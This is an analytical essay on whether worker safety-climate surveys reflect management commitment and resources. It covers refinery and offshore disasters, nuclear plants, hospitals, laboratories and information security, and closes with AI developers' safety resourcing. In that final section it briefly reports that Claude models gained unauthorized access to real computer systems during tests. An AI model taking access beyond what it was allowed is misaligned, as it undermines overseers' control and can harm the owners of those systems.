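Random assignment may weaken the signal of management commitment. When an executive decides to spend a morning in the emergency department, staff can infer that she thinks it worth her time. They can infer much less if they know she is there because her hospital was drawn for a study. The trial might therefore underestimate the effect of visits that executives choose to make. The same problem applies when workers know that their supervisor is being coached.

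Tucker and Singer also estimated the cost of each solution in the 24 areas, though they did not vary spending. The solutions ranged from a coating for one window to hiring several people to transport patients. Total spending had no detectable association with nurses' ratings. This is weak evidence against the idea that staff judge management by how much it spends, because the estimates were rough (every solution counted as $250, $5,000 or $150,000) and nurses may not have known what the solutions cost.

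None of these trials varied safety budgets, staffing or equipment. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn observe in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* that earlier experiments on safety climate focused mainly on how supervisors interact with employees. Zohar and Polachek removed from their audit any hazard that depended on senior management, which would include many that are expensive to fix. The trials support the claim that supervisors' conduct affects workers' perceptions, and give some support to the claim that those perceptions affect behavior. They don't show whether workers would notice a larger safety budget or a bigger safety team.

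The measures that most improve perceptions may also differ from those that prevent the most injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches. Programs to improve safety climate had modest effects over short periods. A company could therefore raise its climate score by coaching supervisors without funding its most effective safety measures.

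An employer could test the effect of resources without permanently denying them to anyone. Suppose it plans to add safety staff at 30 sites over two years. It could randomize the order in which sites get them and survey every site between rounds, using the sites still waiting as controls. If it announced the new positions at only half of the sites, it could also learn whether workers notice such spending without being told.

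## Major-accident industries: what surveys showed before and after disasters

Most injuries studied in safety climate research are minor. Refineries, oil platforms and nuclear plants also have to prevent leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. This work is called process safety. A survey on Norway's Snorre A platform gave little warning of a gas blowout in 2004. At BP's refinery in Texas City, workers described the dangers to surveyors a few months before an explosion killed 15 people.

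### Why a low injury rate can mislead

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined BP's refineries after the explosion. It stresses that personal safety hazards and process safety hazards have different causes. For example, a refinery can prevent falls by making people wear harnesses, but harnesses don't stop a pipe from corroding. Slips and vehicle accidents mostly hurt one worker at a time, while a process accident can also harm people who live nearby.

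Injury rates can even improve while process safety gets worse. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes this pattern at the Texas City refinery. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" rate of recordable injuries, but incidents in which material escaped from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

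Disasters are also too rare for researchers to check directly whether a survey predicts them. Suppose 50 refineries have a poor safety climate and 50 have a good one, and the yearly chance of a disastrous explosion is 1 in 500 at each refinery with a poor climate and 1 in 1,000 at each of the others. Over ten years, we would expect an average of one explosion across the refineries with poor climates and 0.5 across the others. But the chance that the refineries with poor climates have more explosions is only about 47 percent. Otherwise the two groups have the same number (usually zero) or the refineries with good climates have more. Even if a survey correctly identified the refineries with twice the risk, researchers probably couldn't confirm this from a decade of explosions.

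Researchers therefore study less serious but much more common events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks and small fires. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway counted 18 hydrocarbon leaks at the country's onshore plants in 2021. But a survey that predicts small leaks will predict explosions only if the two have similar causes.

### Snorre A

In November 2004 the oil company Statoil lost control of an old well at Snorre A, a floating platform in the North Sea, while preparing to reuse part of it. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how a cloud of gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. The crew stopped production and cut the main power, as the procedures required, and helicopters took most people to nearby platforms. About 35 stayed behind. They broke several safety rules to restore power, which they needed to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, and after several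 attempts they stopped the gas.

The Norwegian regulator investigated and found failures in planning, risk assessment and compliance with procedures, along with too little involvement by managers. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture of optimizing business performance, which they think had come to govern safety-critical work.

Staff had filled in a safety culture survey in 2003, and their answers were generally favorable. *Assessing Safety Culture* (2009), by the safety researcher Stian Antonsen, compares the survey with two investigations of the blowout. The investigators described the platform very differently from the staff. Antonsen took the mismatch as a reason to doubt that such surveys can predict major accidents.

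The case shows that a good score doesn't guarantee safety. It is weaker evidence that surveys have no predictive value, because even a useful survey will sometimes be wrong, and we can't tell how often from one platform.

Investigators also look for failures knowing that an accident happened, and they might find many of the same failures on a platform that never had a blowout. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who blame a poor safety culture may stop looking for other causes too early. The investigations may therefore have been too harsh, although the survey was probably too favorable.

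### What workers said before Texas City

In 2004 three workers died at the Texas City refinery, and a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Late that year, the refinery's manager commissioned a safety culture assessment to learn what he called the "brutal facts". The Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported its findings in January 2005. The CSB quotes them at length.

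Telos found that the refinery rewarded meeting production and budget targets before anything else. It named production pressure, time pressure and understaffing as the major causes of accidents there. Training was inadequate. Dangerous conditions persisted after workers reported them, and the workers were told this was because the unit could not be shut down at that moment. Many people feared a catastrophe, and the consultants had never seen such intense worry among those "closest to the valve".

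Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about explosions. The consultants' explanation was that injuries and budgets counted for or against a manager immediately, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come later, when someone else was in charge.

Telos also credited the refinery's manager with a strong commitment to safety, but found that it "is undermined by the lack of resources to address severe hazards". This is direct evidence that employees can distinguish a leader's commitment from the resources for safety. A questionnaire that averaged the two could have hidden the lack of resources.

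BP's refining leadership had meanwhile asked its refineries to cut their 2005 budgets by 25 percent. The manager argued that this was too much and got less than half of the cut reversed. By his own account, news of the cut weakened workers' belief that management was sincere about changing the culture. The refinery had made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, so workers would have found it hard to see the cut as unavoidable.

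Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003–2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An employee who saw only the total might have concluded that management was investing in safety, when some of the money went to problems caused by earlier neglect.

The refinery's leaders accepted the Telos findings and presented them to two BP vice presidents in February 2005. On March 17 the manager summarized the findings for his supervisors and said safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. According to the CSB, BP's executives had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved.

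Six days later, operators restarting one of the units overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Managers had known before the startup that three pieces of equipment needed to run the tower safely were faulty, including the instrument that measured its liquid level.

### What the Baker Panel found afterward

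At the CSB's urging, BP set up the Baker Panel to assess safety oversight and culture at BP's five American refineries, not to find the causes of the explosion. The panel surveyed the workforce about process safety, interviewed workers and managers, reviewed documents and sent technical experts to each site.

The Baker Panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. Trust between workers and management varied more. The panel described Cherry Point, in Washington state, as very open and trusting, and Carson, in California, as generally open and trusting. It found that BP had not established such trust at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although conditions seemed to be improving at Texas City and Whiting. So a refinery can have an open, trusting workforce and still have serious weaknesses in process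 safety.

The panel concluded that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety. Some workers did a lot of overtime, and head office had overloaded the refineries with well-intentioned initiatives. But the panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. This is even harder to determine from surveys, since workers seldom know why repairs are late or crews are short.

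The findings also give some reason to doubt that the Telos survey predicted the explosion. All five refineries had serious problems, but only one exploded in March 2005. If Telos had surveyed the other four, it might have heard some of the same complaints. Telos's findings justified urgent repairs, but could not have shown where or when an accident would happen.

### Why the two surveys gave such different warnings

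One reason may be how the researchers gathered information. At Texas City, the consultants combined a questionnaire with interviews, in which people could raise hazards that nobody had thought to ask about. Antonsen tested a survey of the Snorre A staff, and a survey with fixed answers can reveal only the problems its items cover. Texas City's manager had also asked for bad news, which may have made people more willing to give it.

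The respondents probably also differed in what they knew. At Texas City, people who worked with the failing equipment every day could see its condition. Engineers plan well operations largely onshore, so many of the staff on Snorre A may have been unable to judge how thoroughly the risks of this operation had been assessed. Their answers could therefore have been honest but missed the problem.

*Survey reveals offshore risk* (News in English, 2010) reports that Norway's regulator later put more specific questions to 231 platform chiefs, operations leaders, technical staff and worker representatives, who were likely to know the answers. Some admitted that operations had started without measures to reduce the risk. Such an admission is more useful than a general opinion of management because an inspector can follow it up.

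Timing may explain some of the difference. The Snorre A survey could have preceded the blowout by more than a year, while the Telos report preceded the explosion by two months. Texas City's workers had also just lived through a fire and three deaths. Their fears partly reflected past accidents, and Snorre A's staff might have answered differently after a serious scare.

The two managements also received different survey results. Statoil's were favorable and gave its managers little reason to look further, so a better questionnaire might have helped on Snorre A. BP's managers at Texas City received a clear warning and passed it upward, but the company did not pay for the needed repairs in time.

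### Fires and leaks at chemical sites

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared process safety climate with incidents at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer. The 7,728 employees surveyed in 2007 answered 12 items, a few of which came from the Baker Panel's survey. The researchers correlated each site's average answer to each item with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. The table shows some of their results for fires that did less than $10,000 of damage and for moderately serious releases into the environment.

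| Item | Small fires: before | Small fires: after | Releases: before | Releases: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site does routine housekeeping well | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| Problems are promptly corrected | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Systems prevent large backlogs | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Management focuses on process safety in audits and inspections | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
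| Operators can act at once, even shut down, if safety devices fail | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Employees' views of housekeeping and prompt correction predicted incidents fairly well, while their views of management's focus in audits barely predicted them. Payne and colleagues suspect that ordinary workers can't tell whether the processing equipment is well maintained but can easily see whether anyone looks after the site. If so, surveys should ask about the results of management's decisions as well as its priorities. But a manager could keep the floors clean while postponing expensive repairs, so a tidy site is an imperfect sign.

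Chance could explain more of these results than the table suggests. With 12 items, three kinds of incident, four levels of severity and two years, the researchers calculated 288 correlations. Fifteen were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. All 15 were negative, and 14 involved housekeeping or prompt correction, which makes the pattern somewhat less likely to be due to chance. But sites that have many incidents one year may have many the next, so one chance correlation could easily appear several times.

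The study also offers little evidence about disasters. Payne and colleagues had to leave out the most severe category, which included property damage above $150,000, because it was so rare. The next most serious fires averaged about one for every ten sites in the year after the survey, and none of the 12 items predicted them. Any real link was harder to detect because the company had a strong safety record and its sites gave similar answers to many items.

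### Hydrocarbon leaks offshore

Gas and oil leaks are a closer proxy for disasters, because a leak is often the first step toward an explosion. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used answers from 2,188 people at an oil and gas company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climates had more leaks over the next 12 months. Climate also explained more of the variance in leaks than technical indicators did, so it may have reflected something those indicators missed.

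This is some of the best evidence that workers' perceptions are related to major hazards. However, installations with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey also had worse safety climates. As in the injury studies, past leaks or worn equipment could therefore explain part of the link.

An earlier offshore study compared fewer installations. *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments* (Mearns, Whitaker and Flin, 2003) reports surveys of 13 installations in two separate years, with 682 and 806 respondents, and found that some climate scales were associated with official accident statistics. With 13 installations, a correlation must be at least 0.55 in size to be statistically significant. Surveying more people on each installation makes its average more reliable but does not lower that threshold.

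### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has unusually many independent records. In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed 63 nuclear sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received 2,876 usable responses. After they removed weak survey items, 60 remained, 20 of which measured management's commitment to safety.

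Respondents could also answer "do not know/no opportunity to observe", which partly addresses Guldenmund's objection that workers will give an opinion on matters they know nothing about.

The table shows how perceived management commitment correlated with several records for the year of the survey and the year after. Correlations stronger than about −0.25 are statistically significant.

| Record | 2010 | 2011 |
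|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Concerns that staff reported to the regulator | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.44 | −0.21 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Accidents that injured staff | −0.01 | −0.23 |

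In 2010, perceived management commitment was correlated with reactor shutdowns and human error but not with staff injuries, another sign that injury records can be a poor measure of process safety. But the correlation with injuries was stronger in 2011, so the difference in 2010 may be partly due to chance.

The links are modest. A correlation of −0.34 means perceived commitment accounts for about 12 percent of the variance in unplanned shutdowns. The 2010 records also include months before the survey, so only the 2011 figures test whether the survey predicted later outcomes. Perceived commitment correlated at 0.98 with the overall score, partly because it supplied a third of the items, so the data can't show whether management commitment matters more than the rest of the safety climate.

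None of these records concerns a nuclear accident. An unplanned shutdown is usually a response to an unexpected condition and can mean that the safety systems worked. The study gives reasonable evidence that staff can recognize a poorly run plant, but its relevance to the risk of a meltdown depends on how well such records reflect that risk.

In *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a healthy safety culture as one in which leaders ensure that staff, equipment, procedures and other resources are "available and adequate to support nuclear safety". This wording could be adapted into a survey item, though few workers could judge whether resources are adequate across a whole plant. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) complains that the NRC's 2011 policy statement encourages but does not require plant owners to maintain a positive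 safety culture.

### Dangers that employees already know about

A company should not treat a good survey score as proof that its major hazards are under control. No one can show that these surveys predict disasters, and the one on Snorre A was falsely reassuring. A critic could go further and call surveys useless against catastrophe.

A survey can be useful even if it does not predict accidents. The CSB cites research by Andrew Hopkins showing that someone in the organization typically knows about the failures that lead to a major accident, while those in charge either do not know or do not act. An anonymous survey can gather what employees know and show senior managers how many of them are worried, as the Texas City survey did well. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because it can come from people who have seen a specific danger, while a good score may only mean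 that nobody has noticed one.

BP's managers already had much of this information. A 2002 study and a 2003 audit had found the refinery's equipment in poor condition, and its business plan for 2005 included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The survey mainly added evidence that the workforce saw the same dangers and blamed them on money and staffing. That evidence could be valuable to a board or regulator that hears mostly from managers.

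Regulators can ignore surveys too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) claims that numerous surveys of the NRC's own employees found that too many feared reprisal. The group has long criticized the agency, but if it is right, the problem persisted even after repeated surveys identified it.

Companies were also slow to use the survey that the Baker Panel produced after the Texas City accident. For *The impact of the BP baker report*, Rodriguez, Payne and colleagues (2011) surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel reported. The respondents thought the panel's findings applied well beyond BP, but said few organizations had used its survey, which was publicly available.

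Surveys are least useful when a dangerous practice has come to seem normal. In the five years before the explosion, Texas City's operators filled the tower above the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters of startups. They did not report this, perhaps because nothing bad had happened, so a survey would probably not have revealed it either. The plant's computers had recorded the levels, but managers did not review the records.

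## Hospitals, research laboratories and information security

A poor safety climate in a hospital mostly harms patients, whereas one in a refinery or nuclear plant can harm both workers and the public. Most survey respondents in hospitals are nurses, doctors and other trained staff. Hospitals are therefore a good place to test whether perceived management commitment still matters when the respondents are professionals and someone else gets hurt. Researchers have also surveyed laboratory scientists, who are highly trained but often endanger themselves, and office workers, whose security mistakes can harm their whole organization.

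### How hospital surveys ask about management and staffing

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released its Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture in 2004 and a shorter version in 2019. Although "culture" is in its name, the survey measures climate, because its items mostly ask for perceptions. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* lists three items about hospital management. One is that management's actions "show that patient safety is a top priority". Another is that management "provides adequate resources to improve patient safety", where resources cover training, equipment, materials and staff. The third, worded negatively, is that management seems interested in safety only after something has gone wrong.

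Four more items, including "we have enough staff to handle the workload", cover staffing and work pace in the respondent's own unit. In another, respondents say whether their supervisor wants people to work faster at busy times, "even if it means taking shortcuts".

Zohar and Luria combined priority and resources in one score, but this survey lets researchers compare them. Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues tested a draft of it on 4,345 staff at 25 American hospitals in *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*. The percentages of favorable answers exclude people who skipped the item or chose "does not apply or don't know".

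| Item | Favorable answers | Does not apply or don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Management's actions show that safety is a top priority | 83% | 5% |
| Management provides adequate resources for safety | 71% | 14% |
| Management is interested in safety only after an adverse event (disagreeing is favorable) | 55% | 14% |
| Management regularly walks around units to ask about safety | 44% | 22% |
| Our unit has enough staff for the workload | 50% | under 1% |

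At least about a third of the staff must have thought that management put safety first without agreeing that their unit had enough people. So hospital staff don't judge management's priorities by staffing alone. For example, they may blame a shortage of nurses on the labor market.

Resources still seem to be central to how staff see hospital management. In factor analysis, an item's loading shows how closely it follows what the items in its group have in common. Of the three management items in the final survey, the one on resources had the highest loading (0.82), slightly above the one on management's actions (0.78). With only three items, this can't show how resources compare with the many other things managers do. Across the 25 hospitals, ratings of management correlated at 0.64 with ratings of staffing and work pace, and at 0.81 with ratings of how well units communicated about errors.

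Chinese data show a similar difference between management and resources. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* counted "problematic" answers, those that indicate a poor climate. Among physicians, these made up about 12 percent of answers on the organization's resources for safety but 4 percent of answers on senior managers' engagement. Among nurses, the figures were 10 and 2 percent.

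In the American test, one person in seven could not or did not judge the hospital's resources, though nearly everyone could judge the staffing of their own unit. This fits Guldenmund's objection that workers know little about decisions made at the top. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, a study of an Irish intensive care unit, found that staff saw hospital management's support for safety quite differently from that of their direct managers. The hospital was running more than 20 quality and safety programs, but front-line staff may have known little about them. *Safety climate in hospitals* (Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 713 Austrian nurses and midwives, and the items on management and leadership were among the most often left blank and the lowest rated.

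Small changes in wording can change the scores a lot. In an earlier test at 44 hospitals, Sorra and colleagues randomly gave staff either the old AHRQ survey or a first draft of the new one. Scores on the draft were 17 percentage points higher on average, although both groups worked in the same hospitals. The team then changed some items back toward the original wording. A figure such as "71 percent favorable" therefore means little unless it is compared with other answers to the same questions.

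### A questionnaire from aviation

The other widely used hospital survey, the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, was adapted from an airline survey. Researchers had found that most airline accidents involved failures of teamwork, leadership or speaking up, so they wrote a questionnaire on these subjects for flight crews. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) reports that about a quarter of the flight crew items proved useful in medicine. The team added new items after talking to health workers and adapted the wording to each setting. For example, "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes" became an item about operating rooms.

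Answers from 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas fitted six factors, including safety climate, perceptions of management and working conditions. Management was therefore separate from safety climate, whereas Zohar and Luria define it as the core of safety climate. This difference may reflect the questionnaire's origins more than it reflects hospitals, because a survey that began with the teamwork of flight crews is likely to put less weight on management at headquarters.

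Respondents also wrote down their top three recommendations for improving patient safety. They made more requests for extra staff in intensive care units where staff more readily admitted that stress affected their work. An open question like this can reveal a shortage that the fixed items don't cover.

Hospital questionnaires also vary in quality. *Measuring safety climate in health care* (Flin, Burns and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies and found weaknesses in the theory behind the questionnaires and in the reporting of their statistical properties.

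### Do the scores predict harm to patients?

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies that compared survey scores with adverse events, which are harm caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. In 76 percent of the studies, better scores were associated with fewer adverse events.

That percentage probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Vikan and colleagues counted a study as finding a link even if only some dimensions of the survey were related to only some kinds of harm. The original AHRQ survey has 12 dimensions. If all 12 were unrelated to harm and independent of one another, a study that compared them with a single outcome would still have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one significant link in the expected direction. The dimensions are correlated, which lowers that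 chance, but looking at several kinds of harm, as many studies did, raises it.

Self-reports don't explain the result. Six of the seven studies that relied on nurses' own estimates of how often patients were harmed found a link, but so did 16 of the 21 that used registers or patients' charts, almost the same share as in the whole review.

The larger studies are less encouraging. Eight studies surveyed at least 3,000 staff and took their outcomes from registers or charts (lead authors Shahian, Mardon, Olds, Singer, Rosen, Brubakk, Davenport and Camargo).

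| Study | Staff | Sites | Outcome | Link with better scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahian (2018) | 214,338 | 171 hospitals | Deaths within 30 days | None |
| Mardon (2010) | 56,480 | 179 hospitals | Complications | Fewer |
| Olds (2017) | 27,009 | 600 hospitals | Deaths in hospital | Fewer, until adjusted for nurses' work environment |
| Singer (2009) | 18,223 | 91 hospitals | Complications | Fewer |
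| Rosen (2010) | 9,309 | 30 hospitals | Complications | None for the overall score |
| Brubakk (2019) | 8,800 | 20 hospitals | Deaths within 7 days | Fewer |
| Davenport (2007) | 6,083 | 52 hospitals | Surgical complications and deaths | None for safety climate |
| Camargo (2012) | 3,562 | 62 emergency units | Preventable harm | None |

Only half of these studies found a link, and in one of the four it disappeared after adjustment. A likely reason is that most patients who die in hospital die because they were very ill, so even a large effect of climate on errors would be hard to see in death rates. Averaging over a whole hospital also hides differences between its units. The null results are still a good reason to doubt that a hospital's overall score is very informative about how safe its patients are.

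In Mardon's study, hospitals had fewer complications where staff rated management's support for safety more highly, and the same was true of ratings for staffing. A 2010 study by Huang and colleagues, covering 30 intensive care units and 65,978 patients, found lower death rates where staff thought better of management (p = 0.005). Higher scores on the safety climate scale were associated with shorter stays. However, if Huang's team compared all six scales of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire with both outcomes, there was about a 6 percent probability of getting at least one result as strong as the one for management by chance.

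The Olds study adjusted for nurses' work environment, which included having enough staff to get the work done and chances to discuss patients' care. After that adjustment, nurses' view of the safety climate no longer predicted deaths (p = 0.316). Perhaps staffing matters rather than climate, or perhaps management shows its commitment to safety by hiring enough nurses, in which case the adjustment removed part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The results fit either explanation, and both suggest that an employer should ask about staffing directly.

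A 2006 study by Hofmann comes closest to Zohar's approach. It used a revised version of Zohar's questionnaire with 1,127 nurses in 81 hospital units, and coordinators then collected data on medication errors and urinary tract infections over three months. Units with better climates had fewer of both, though the link with medication errors depended on how complex the patients' cases were. Zohar's approach can therefore carry over to harm to people other than the workers surveyed. A 2021 study with another revision of the questionnaire found no link with deaths or with failures to rescue patients from complications, but it covered only two hospitals and so had little chance of detecting one.

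Small studies can easily show a link in either direction. *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?* (Farup, 2015) compared two Norwegian medical departments and found more adverse events in the one with the better score. With only two departments, that would happen half the time even if scores and harm were unrelated. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth* used direct observation of births at six Brazilian maternity hospitals and found fewer bad outcomes where scores were higher. Observation avoids the problem of unreported errors, but six hospitals are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

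When studies use incident reports as the outcome, a good climate can look harmful, because staff who trust their managers report more incidents. In one of the reviewed studies, units that rated management higher also reported more patient falls. Camargo's team found that emergency units with better climates had more "near misses" that were caught in time. Vikan and colleagues consider this a favorable sign, because a safe unit should catch errors.

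### Managers and nurses describe different hospitals

In *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture™ (SOPS®) Hospital Survey 2.0*, Hare, Tapia and colleagues (2022) combined answers from about 206,000 staff at 400 American hospitals. Among managers and other leaders, 80 percent rated their unit's safety as excellent or very good, compared with 59 percent of nurses. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture*, a study of operating theaters in six Norwegian hospitals, found that unit leaders and administrators gave the highest ratings on 12 of 13 measures.

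Managers may know about safety work that nurses never see, and they also have a reason to think well of a unit they run. The Norwegian study raises both possibilities. It also notes that leaders seemed more than twice as likely as others to report adverse events, so they were not simply unaware of problems.

Records of harm give some support to the nurses. Vikan and colleagues point to three studies in which front-line staff's scores were more strongly related to harm than those of managers and administrators. We would expect this if people who work with patients notice dangers sooner. The difference is also a good reason to report managers' answers separately, because otherwise a hospital could improve its score just by surveying more managers. Suppose a hospital has only managers and nurses, who answer at the rates Hare and colleagues found. About 61 percent of its ratings would be excellent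 or very good if managers made up 8 percent of respondents, and about 65 percent if they made up 30 percent.

Responses also differ between staff groups. *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on working conditions, leadership, and safety climate* found that physicians rated staffing and management's support for safety more favorably than nurses did. The nurses may have been judging worse conditions, since a ward can be short of nurses when it has enough doctors. In the Chinese hospitals, though, physicians had the highest rate of problematic answers (10.2 percent, against 7.5 percent for managers), so higher professional status doesn't reliably make people more positive.

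In the American data, 71 percent of people in their first year in a unit rated its safety as excellent or very good, compared with 64 percent of those who had been there for one to five years. This fits Zohar's account, since newcomers have seen fewer conflicts between safety and other goals. They may also simply be more enthusiastic.

Money may affect the views of people in more senior roles too. Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Climate*, compared infection-control specialists with quality directors at 149 California hospitals. The specialists rated senior managers' engagement slightly higher (21.4 against 20.4 points), and having an independent budget predicted more positive perceptions. This is one of the few results that connect perceptions of senior managers with a specific decision about money. But executives who grant such a budget may also support safety in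 other ways, so the budget itself might not have improved the ratings.

### Research laboratories

Scientists don't necessarily take more precautions than most workers, even though they know more about the hazards they handle. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes a survey by Schröder and colleagues of 991 researchers at universities, 133 in government laboratories and 120 in industry. University researchers were the least likely to wear protective equipment. Researchers were also less likely to wear it if they thought their experiments carried little risk.

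Companies may enforce their rules more strictly than universities, which would fit the view that people respond to what management insists on. But industrial and academic researchers also do different experiments, and comparing how often they wear goggles doesn't show what they think of their supervisors.

The same paper discusses two accidents in which researchers wore no protective equipment and had no standard operating procedure. Nobody required the equipment in one laboratory, and the researchers in the other had underestimated or misunderstood the risk. The University of California's safety center, which investigated the second accident, warned that researchers come to see themselves as experts in a hazard they handle routinely, and that "perceived familiarity can shift the awareness level from cautiousness to complacency".

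A survey is unlikely to reveal a danger that people no longer notice, such as the overfilled tower at Texas City. Expertise therefore makes a chemist's answers more informative about some hazards but less informative about those she has become used to.

Schröder compared types of employer, so the comparison doesn't show how often deadlines lead scientists to skip precautions, or whether senior and junior scientists see the same climate. A gap between the two groups, like the one in hospitals, seems likely because a professor chooses whether to spend a grant on a new fume hood or another instrument, while a student sees only which one arrives. But the gap could be smaller than in hospitals, because a professor may work at the next bench, much closer to the danger than a hospital executive is.

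### Information security

An employee who opens an attachment from an unknown sender can infect every computer on the company's network. Chan, Woon and Kankanhalli (2005), in *Perceptions of Information Security in the Workplace*, reasoned that such mistakes resemble unsafe acts in a factory and adapted ideas from safety climate research to explain them. They replaced physical safety with information security as the goal that other work might take priority over, and gave a 28-item questionnaire to 140 employees of two large organizations that relied heavily on computers.

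Employees perceived a better security climate when they rated the practices of management and their supervisors more highly, and coworkers also influenced the climate. A better climate predicted more compliance with security rules, as did employees' confidence that they could follow them. Management was therefore one of three influences on the climate rather than its core dimension.

The study is weak evidence about what employees do. The researchers measured climate and compliance with the same questionnaire, so same-source bias could have inflated the link between them. They also studied only two organizations, too few to test whether companies with better climates are more secure. An employer could get better evidence, though only about one kind of mistake, by sending harmless imitation phishing emails to every department and comparing how many people click in each one with its earlier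 climate score.

A later paper, *Employees are not the weakest link*, questions whether compliance is the right thing to study. It adapts Christian and colleagues' model of workplace safety, but argues that companies should treat security as a problem of system design. An email system that blocks dangerous attachments protects the network whether or not employees are careful, much as a machine guard protects a distracted worker.

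If that is right, a company could have a good security climate by Chan's measure and still be easy to attack because it never paid for the filter. Most office workers couldn't tell, since they see the training and the reminders but don't know which attachments a better system would have stopped. The security engineers probably could, so a survey about resources for security should report their answers separately.

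## What AI lab employees can see of safety resourcing

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Making a model safer takes many of the same resources as making it more capable, including engineers, time before a launch, and compute (processing time on large clusters of specialized chips). Safety resourcing is how much of these resources a developer gives to safety work. Most employees see only part of it, much as office workers see the security training but don't notice that the email filter is missing.

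### Compute and headcount

A safety researcher notices a shortage of compute when her experiments wait for days in a queue. The engineers who run the clusters can compare her team's allocation with other teams'. A lawyer or salesperson probably knows only what executives announce.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* mentions this among the controversies over the company's approach to safety.

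Even insiders could have found it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping this pledge, because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If the company's total compute later grew fivefold, 20 percent of the old total would be 4 percent of the new one, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge while the share of compute going to alignment shrank.

Most employees can search a staff directory, so headcount seems easier to judge, but the count depends on who is classed as safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

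Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. Many people do some safety work without having it in their job title. For example, Olson's count might leave out a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model. Adding 150 such engineers would raise the total for all four companies by 40 percent.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses that began in early April. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

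Product engineers almost certainly noticed this, and they knew which features the company had given up. By Zohar's reasoning, they should learn more about management's priorities from that than from a statement of principles. The effort began more than three months before Anthropic reported, on July 30, that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It was therefore not a response to bad publicity, although the company had a reason to publicize the effort afterward.

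The move is still ambiguous evidence of a commitment to safety. Better security protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public, and reliability keeps the service running for paying customers. Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 engineers went to each kind of work. The effort also took precedence over some research, so a safety researcher whose project stopped could reasonably have seen it as a loss for safety.

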